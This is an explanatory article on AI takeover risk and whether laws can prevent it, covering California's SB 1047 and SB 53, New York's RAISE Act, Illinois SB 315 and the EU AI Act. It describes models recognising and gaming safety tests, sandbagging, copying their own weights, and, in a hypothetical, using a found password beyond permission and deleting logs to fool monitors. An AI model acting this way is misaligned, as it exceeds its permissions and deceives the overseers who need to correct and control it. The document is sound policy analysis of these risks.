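# Can regulation, government audits and safety spending prevent an AI takeover?

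## The claim, and the conditions it depends on

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would gain decisive control over human affairs, suddenly or gradually, and people would be unable to reverse it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry decades ago. Experts disagree about whether it could happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, records that some specialists find even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

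A common view is that people can prevent an AI takeover if they act early. Governments would pass laws, track the computing power and software behind the most capable systems, and send auditors into the companies that build them. Public and private money would pay for safety research, and companies would act responsibly because they need the public's trust. How well this could work depends partly on the kind of takeover.

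### Losing control, fast and slow

Loss of control, of which a takeover is the extreme case, means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator authorised and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "costly" and "impossible". The distinction also matters for prevention, which is the only remedy if control cannot be regained. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

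In one possible sudden takeover, a company has its newest model work on designing the next one, and lets it write code and start training runs. The model has picked up a goal that nobody intended, but it recognises safety tests and passes them. It copies itself to outside servers, and by the time anyone notices, it has enough machines, money and access to infrastructure to defeat every attempt to shut it down. Researchers have seen crude forms of some of these behaviours in the laboratory, including a model that copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) to a new server. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not combine such behaviours reliably, over a long period and in the real world.

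An AI takeover could happen slowly, without a rogue machine or a breakthrough. A bank might let AI decide on loans because its rivals do, and a ministry might let it draft the budget. Each step saves money, but each year fewer people can do the work without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over society's main systems in this way until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of such accounts, describes the result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions stop serving human interests. Researchers call it passive loss of control when people hand over decisions, and active loss of control when AI systems work around human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive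 form to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems.

An inspector could, in principle, catch the model in the laboratory. An inspector would have no similar chance in the story of the bank and the ministry, where nobody breaks a rule and every decision looks sensible. Audits and chip tracking therefore defend mostly against a sudden takeover, and a slow one could still happen even if they succeeded completely.

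### Three points where a rule can apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To train one, developers use computers to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's billions or trillions of internal numbers until its outputs score well. The computing power this takes, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, so a law can set a compute threshold above which a duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies.

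Internal deployment follows training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. At this stage the model is already doing real work, before any release to customers or the public.

Much regulation applies when a product is released, an approach taken from product law, which treats goods as a public matter once they are sold. For AI, that may be too late. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house, which comply with any request and aren't offered to outside customers, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use also doesn't produce the signals that alert regulators to trouble with a public product, such as user complaints or press stories. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on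 site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. If *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is right that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies developing them, the sudden takeover described above could be complete before any rule about release applied.

A rule about training applies earliest, but at that stage even the model's developers know little about what it will do, and a regulator has little to go on except the size of the training run.

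### The claim as a chain

In its fullest form the argument for prevention has six links:

1. Building a dangerous model takes a large amount of scarce compute.
2. Only a few actors have that much.
3. Governments can see who has it and what they are doing with it.
4. Inspectors can tell safe work from unsafe.
5. Somebody stops the unsafe work.
6. Safety research finds a safe method in the time this buys.

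Without the sixth link, the stopping would have to go on for ever.

The first two links look fairly strong at present. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. The chips are physical objects housed in large buildings, so governments can hope to track them. But algorithmic progress weakens both links over time by reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

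If each of the six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Raising every link to 90 per cent raises that chance to only 53 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance for the whole chain requires about 98 per cent on each link. One weak link is enough to make the chain unlikely to hold. If five links are at 95 per cent and one is at 30 per cent, the chance that all six hold is about 23 per cent.

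The 80 per cent is an invented number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that any such number must be invented. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the deck, while people who forecast AI catastrophe have neither. The calculation can still show how fast good odds shrink when everything has to go right.

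Multiplication misleads even for that purpose, because it assumes that each link's odds stay the same whether or not the others hold, and they probably don't. A government that has managed to register every large data centre is more likely than most to have competent inspectors and the will to back them. If the first of the six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and each later link has a 95 per cent chance once those before it have held, the chance that all six hold is 62 per cent. Dependence can also lower the total. Strict control of large data centres may push developers towards methods that need less compute, so success at the third link would weaken the first. If each of the six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding and nothing is known about how they affect one another, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

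The chain also leaves out back-ups. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of ten safeguards, any one of which is enough, and each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, ten safeguards protect no better than one. The paper then compares seven techniques for alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and concludes tentatively that many of them share the same weaknesses. Correlation therefore makes back-ups less useful, even though it makes it more likely that every link in a chain holds.

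Back-ups can also make up for a weak link, as when an employee reports something the inspectors missed. If every link had a back-up that caught half its failures, each link's reliability would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, and the chance that they all hold would roughly double, from 26 to 53 per cent. Even if the chain breaks, a takeover may not follow, because the model that slipped through might be harmless or too weak to beat the defences it meets outside.

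### Six conditions

Plenty of measures don't follow this chain. A voluntary accord between companies, say, or pressure from customers, need not involve chips or inspectors at all. But anything meant to prevent a takeover has to meet certain demands, and six of them cover most of what can go wrong:

- Timing: the rule applies before the danger arrives. Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and the best AI systems improve from month to month.
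- Visibility: the overseer can see the work. Developers know what went into a model, what went wrong on the way and how it did on internal tests, and much of this they keep to themselves.
- Judgement: the overseer can tell safe from unsafe.
- Authority: someone can stop the work, even when the developer objects.
- Coverage: the rule binds every actor capable of building a dangerous system, abroad as well as at home.
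- Incentive: those bound have reason to comply. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Judgement is the one condition that a legislature cannot simply grant. A statute can give inspectors access to a company and the power to close a project, but their conclusions depend on the state of the science. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models do on tests before release and what they do afterwards. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed, so an inspector who saw only the scores would have passed them. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on capability tests after being told that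 a high score would bring restrictions.

### Acting before the evidence is in

AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks builds up slowly, so a government may write the wrong rule into law if it acts early, or have no remedy left if it waits for proof. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

Compute thresholds illustrate the risk of regulating early. Several schemes decide who has duties by the amount of compute used in training. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

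As for waiting, the same survey stated in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of this was a takeover, and the February judgement may have been correct for the systems it covered. Still, the evidence had changed within nine months, less time than most major laws take.

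An AI takeover could not be undone, which is a real argument for regulating early, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule. But bad rules attract defenders and are hard to repeal, and some restrictions might increase the danger. Measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure duties, incident reports and whistleblower protection, partly avoid the dilemma of whether to act early, because they impose a fairly small burden if the danger proves small. They can help prevent a takeover only if somebody acts on the evidence.

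### How far to go

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes the most demanding position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default result of building AI far beyond human ability in the near term. They argue that developers cannot inspect the goals a model acquires in training, and that learning to shape those goals reliably may take decades. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high under light regulation and if the United States races ahead with a national project, medium if great powers threaten to sabotage each other's work, and low only under a coordinated global halt.

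These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and depend heavily on the premise about alignment. Rather than an immediate halt, they want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. They concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out and carries some risk of locking in bad conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. One advantage is that an inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs needs to establish only that a run is taking place, which is far easier than deciding whether the resulting model is safe. The plan therefore requires less judgement than its rivals but far more coverage, and governments would still face the question of what is safe when someone proposes lifting the ban.

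"Trust but verify" is the middle position. The phrase entered this debate with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and California's Senate Bill 53, passed the same year, put the idea into law. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and it gives public bodies the power to check. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers see this as an answer to the evidence dilemma, because the first rule produces the facts needed for the next one. They don't claim it is sufficient. California still needs better evaluation methods and fuller reports of serious incidents, and it has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. The approach is most vulnerable on timing, because if recursive self-improvement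 speeds up development as much as some expect, the second rule may come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience instead, through stronger cybersecurity, screening of orders for dangerous biological material, early warning systems and more expertise in government. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be withdrawn long before anyone gave it power over something important. This is persuasive for products that have to win customers' confidence step by step, but less so for internal deployment, where companies already grant models wide permissions with fewer safeguards, and for models that can recognise a test. They reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that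 developers can examine a model's insides and use AI to help detect it. They and MIRI probably disagree most about whether that will hold for much more capable systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restriction can last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a material that is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that rival states can match the leaders within months. Their argument is mainly about misuse by criminals and hostile states. It applies less to a takeover at first, because the danger begins with the few who are ahead, and a rule could bind them. A few months later, the rule would also have to bind the next group. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge weaknesses in their own plan too: the American government has done little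 for resilience so far, and some of the measures they favour, such as the open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Another objection to early rules is that they mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Compliance has fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up may not be able to, and requiring a licence to build models keeps newcomers out altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. They argue that limiting who may have powerful AI would reduce competition and leave many applications dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could be exploited in all of them. It would also confine the deepest safety research to the staff of a few firms. How much of this applies depends on how a rule is written. A disclosure duty that starts at a very high compute threshold affects almost only the largest developers, whereas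 requiring a licence for every capable model would cause the problems critics fear.

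## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier models. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage the worst risks and report serious incidents to the state. California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers before training began and let the state sue them over unsafe models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, became the template for the other two states.

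### SB 1047 and the veto

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the means for a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The shutdown would not have reached copies outside the developer's control, such as those the public had downloaded or those the model had made by moving its own weights to somebody else's server.

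The protocol had to set out the conditions for a shutdown and address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous model, which comes close to recursive self-improvement.

Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything other than training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", broadly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If the risk of that was unreasonable, the developer could not use or release the model.

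Developers would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and for an injunction, a court order that can stop an activity. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a run that used $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

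SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, find out whether they meant to train one, and be able to cut off their access. The requirement would have applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is fast enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

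The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing, in the news outlet CalMatters's summary, that it would curtail innovation. In his veto message he also objected that the bill judged models by size and cost instead of by where people used them, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That warning becomes more serious every year as algorithms improve, but it is a reason to cover more models. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the same compute threshold.

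### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

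Revenue is an odd measure of danger. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train an enormous model and use it only internally, and it would not count as large because it had sold nothing.

A catastrophic risk, in the statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to be doing one of these things:

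- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item brings loss of control into state law. But the words "single incident" exclude a slow takeover in which no one event causes the damage.

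Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. It must describe how they set danger thresholds, what they do when a model crosses one, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a briefing for an Assembly committee, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

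California therefore enforces whatever the company has promised. This makes voluntary commitments binding, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to pause when a model reaches a certain test score is much easier to break than a promise to consider appropriate measures. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

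When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Using a model internally does not require a public report, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. They give the state limited information about models before release, because the company writes them about its own assessments and the statute gives the office no right to examine the model or the tests.

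### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
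- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only behavior that can count as a critical safety incident before anyone has been harmed. If a model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in does not necessarily count.

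Employees can fill some of this gap. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

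This whistleblower protection may do more for prevention than the quarterly summaries, since an employee can report something that management has decided not to call an incident. But it covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected every employee, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

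Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough to face them, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer racing a rival to release is unlikely to change its plans over a fine that small, although a public lawsuit might hurt it more. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

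SB 53 is also slow to update. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold by regulation.

### What New York and Illinois add

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature already had its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The RAISE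 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final act drops the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, uses California's definition of an incident and requires developers to report one within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and a company needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

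New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, and the large developers pay for it. None of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The act lists only ownership, addresses and contact people as the statement's contents, so the requirement only resembles a licence. The office may ask for more, and could perhaps use the statement to collect information about safety. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trains a model and uses it only outside the state could stay outside the act until release.

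Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act follows the same core template as the other two states' laws, with stronger internal whistleblower reporting. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. SB 1047 would have required such audits starting two years earlier.

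Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The audit is independent, but it checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with weak promises could pass easily. It is much harder to say whether any auditor could certify that a model is safe.

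Illinois will also need enough competent auditors. Two California bills address the supply of auditors. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 provided for the Attorney General to designate private bodies to certify developers' safety work. Enrolment makes bad auditors easier to identify and discipline, but competent auditors still have to be trained.

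Before the signing, the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Illinois developers would have 72 hours to notify the state's Emergency Management Agency of an incident.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care; no use or release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As California, plus a disclosure statement | As California, plus an audit |
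| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, reportedly |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A model that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is testing an unreleased model above the compute threshold and asks it to fix a bug on one machine. The model finds a password, logs in to a second machine without permission, and finishes the job from there. The login harms no one and breaks nothing, and an engineer notices it the next day.

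In California, the company probably has no incident to report, because the episode involved no injury, catastrophic harm or deception. If the company writes up the episode in an assessment of risk from internal use, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services with the next quarterly batch. A member of the safety team who thinks the episode reveals a serious danger could report it to the Attorney General.

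If the model also deleted log entries so that the monitoring software would miss what it had done, this would look like the deception that the statute describes. The exemption for tests wouldn't apply, because the company designed this test to see whether the model could fix bugs. The episode would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it has reasons to decide that the episode doesn't.

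A developer that discovers a reportable incident has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Once the New York act is in force, the developer must also tell the responsible New York office within 72 hours if the model has some connection with the state. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the model is still out of the developer's control and lives are in immediate danger.

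California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a company to suspend a model after a safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can review the company's incident report and pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company reported late, misled the public or broke its own safety framework. If that framework promises to suspend a model after such an incident, keeping the model in use is a violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The statute provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

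New York's reporting rules likewise let its office review reports and forward them. In Illinois, the sanction Latham & Watkins describe is a civil penalty. Because California's SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, an attorney general could look for grounds to act in another law, but would then have to persuade a judge while the model kept running.

SB 1047 might have required the developer to report even the first version of the episode within 72 hours. The bill defined an incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If the developer had violated the act, the Attorney General could have asked a court to halt the work, and the developer would already have had the means to comply. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according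 to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, but none has become law.

### Whether disclosure prevents anything

The obvious criticism of these laws is that a company can disclose a danger and carry on. Publishing a framework and sending in a summary doesn't make a model that is about to escape any less dangerous. California's legislators came close to conceding this when they wrote into SB 53 that their intent was transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

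The main reply, from Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, is that disclosure produces the evidence for stronger rules. They hope that what California learns will also inform federal policy. They say much depends on decisions the statute leaves open, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

The states have built on one another's laws. Illinois added its audit requirement just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. But this isn't yet the process the reply describes, because Illinois legislators strengthened California's template before it had produced an official summary of incidents. The first is due only in January 2027. The legislators had a good argument for audits, but it didn't depend on evidence from SB 53, since it was already available in 2024.

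The quality of the evidence is a bigger worry. The most useful reports for preventing a takeover would describe near misses, in which a model got around its restrictions and someone caught it in time, but the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of these. The reports that are filed are confidential, and the yearly summaries give only anonymised totals, though officials may send full reports to the legislature.

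Officials also need people who can interpret the reports, and the state is recruiting from the same small pool of experts as the companies it oversees. One member of the Carnegie writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but the first compulsory audits under any of these laws don't begin until 2028. A process this slow may keep up with dangers that develop gradually and cause smaller incidents along the way, but not with a model that becomes dangerous inside a company within a few months.

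Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A state could require reports of any episode in which a model exceeds its permissions and gets past a safeguard, even if no one is hurt, and could let its attorney general ask a court for a temporary halt. Neither change requires new science, and SB 1047 contained a version of both. Congress could still undo the whole effort, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

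## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator most of the powers that the American state laws leave out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a company's documents, test its models, order it to make them safer and take them off the European market. The Commission's AI Office has had these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But the Act regulates products, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a model that a company is still testing or never sells.

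### Which models count

Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this category. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation, which will matter more as algorithms improve.

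Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Developers reserve computers for large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument.

Articles 53 and 54 require all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and those based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

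- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against intruders.

The Commission counts loss of control among the risks that developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike California's SB 53, Article 55 requires a company to reduce the risk whether or not it has promised to.

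### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't explain how to carry out these duties, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Euronews (2026) reported in August that most leading Western developers had signed it, though Meta had not. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that companies have an incentive to sign because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more questions.

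The Code's Safety and Security chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and AI systems improving other AI systems. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count.

A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model can copy itself to an outside server. The company then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess it again. Around the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning. During training, it runs lighter tests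 at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute.

The company still defines the tiers and makes the first decision about what is acceptable, much as it does in California. But in the EU, a regulator sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model stealing its own weights, even if nobody is hurt. But the Act itself doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

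### When the duties begin

The Commission says the duties to assess and reduce risk last from a model's first large training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act's definitions suggest a later start, because they exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market, and they define a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the sale triggers the duties and that unreleased models may fall outside them.

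Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, agree that the rules don't cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This is narrower than the claim that the rules cover a model's whole life, because it applies only after an accident has reached Europe.

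The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so a company that sells a model in Europe may have to account afterwards for how the model was trained. On that reading, a developer that plans to sell in Europe has a reason to be careful from the start of training, but the Commission may have no power to interrupt a careless training run.

### From a question to a recall

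The Commission's powers form a sequence, which Christoph sets out article by article:

1. Under Article 91, it can require documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
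4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be punished just for withholding information or refusing an evaluation, so it can't protect itself by keeping the regulator ignorant. For the company in the previous section that tested its model and has $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

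Enforcement takes time, because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before issuing an order, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and can end the case there by making the company's promises legally binding. Christoph compares this to settling competition cases. If a binding promise is specific, it might bring safeguards sooner than years of litigation would.

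Article 93 also doesn't expressly mention stopping a training run or internal use. Its strongest remedies concern a model's availability on the market, and a developer can withdraw a model from customers while its own staff keep using it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can require, and suggested cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

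### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Huxiu reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed the requests that day. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set, which had little to do with loss of control, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

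OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins at other organisations before these became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had also received a report about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used the site as a noticeboard from May to July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

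However, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident in May in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A regulator that depends on companies' reports can miss what they leave out, and an unclear definition of a serious incident gives companies an excuse not to report.

The Commission sharpened its language on 11 September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier telling developers to "get their house in order" and mentioning recalls as a last resort. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

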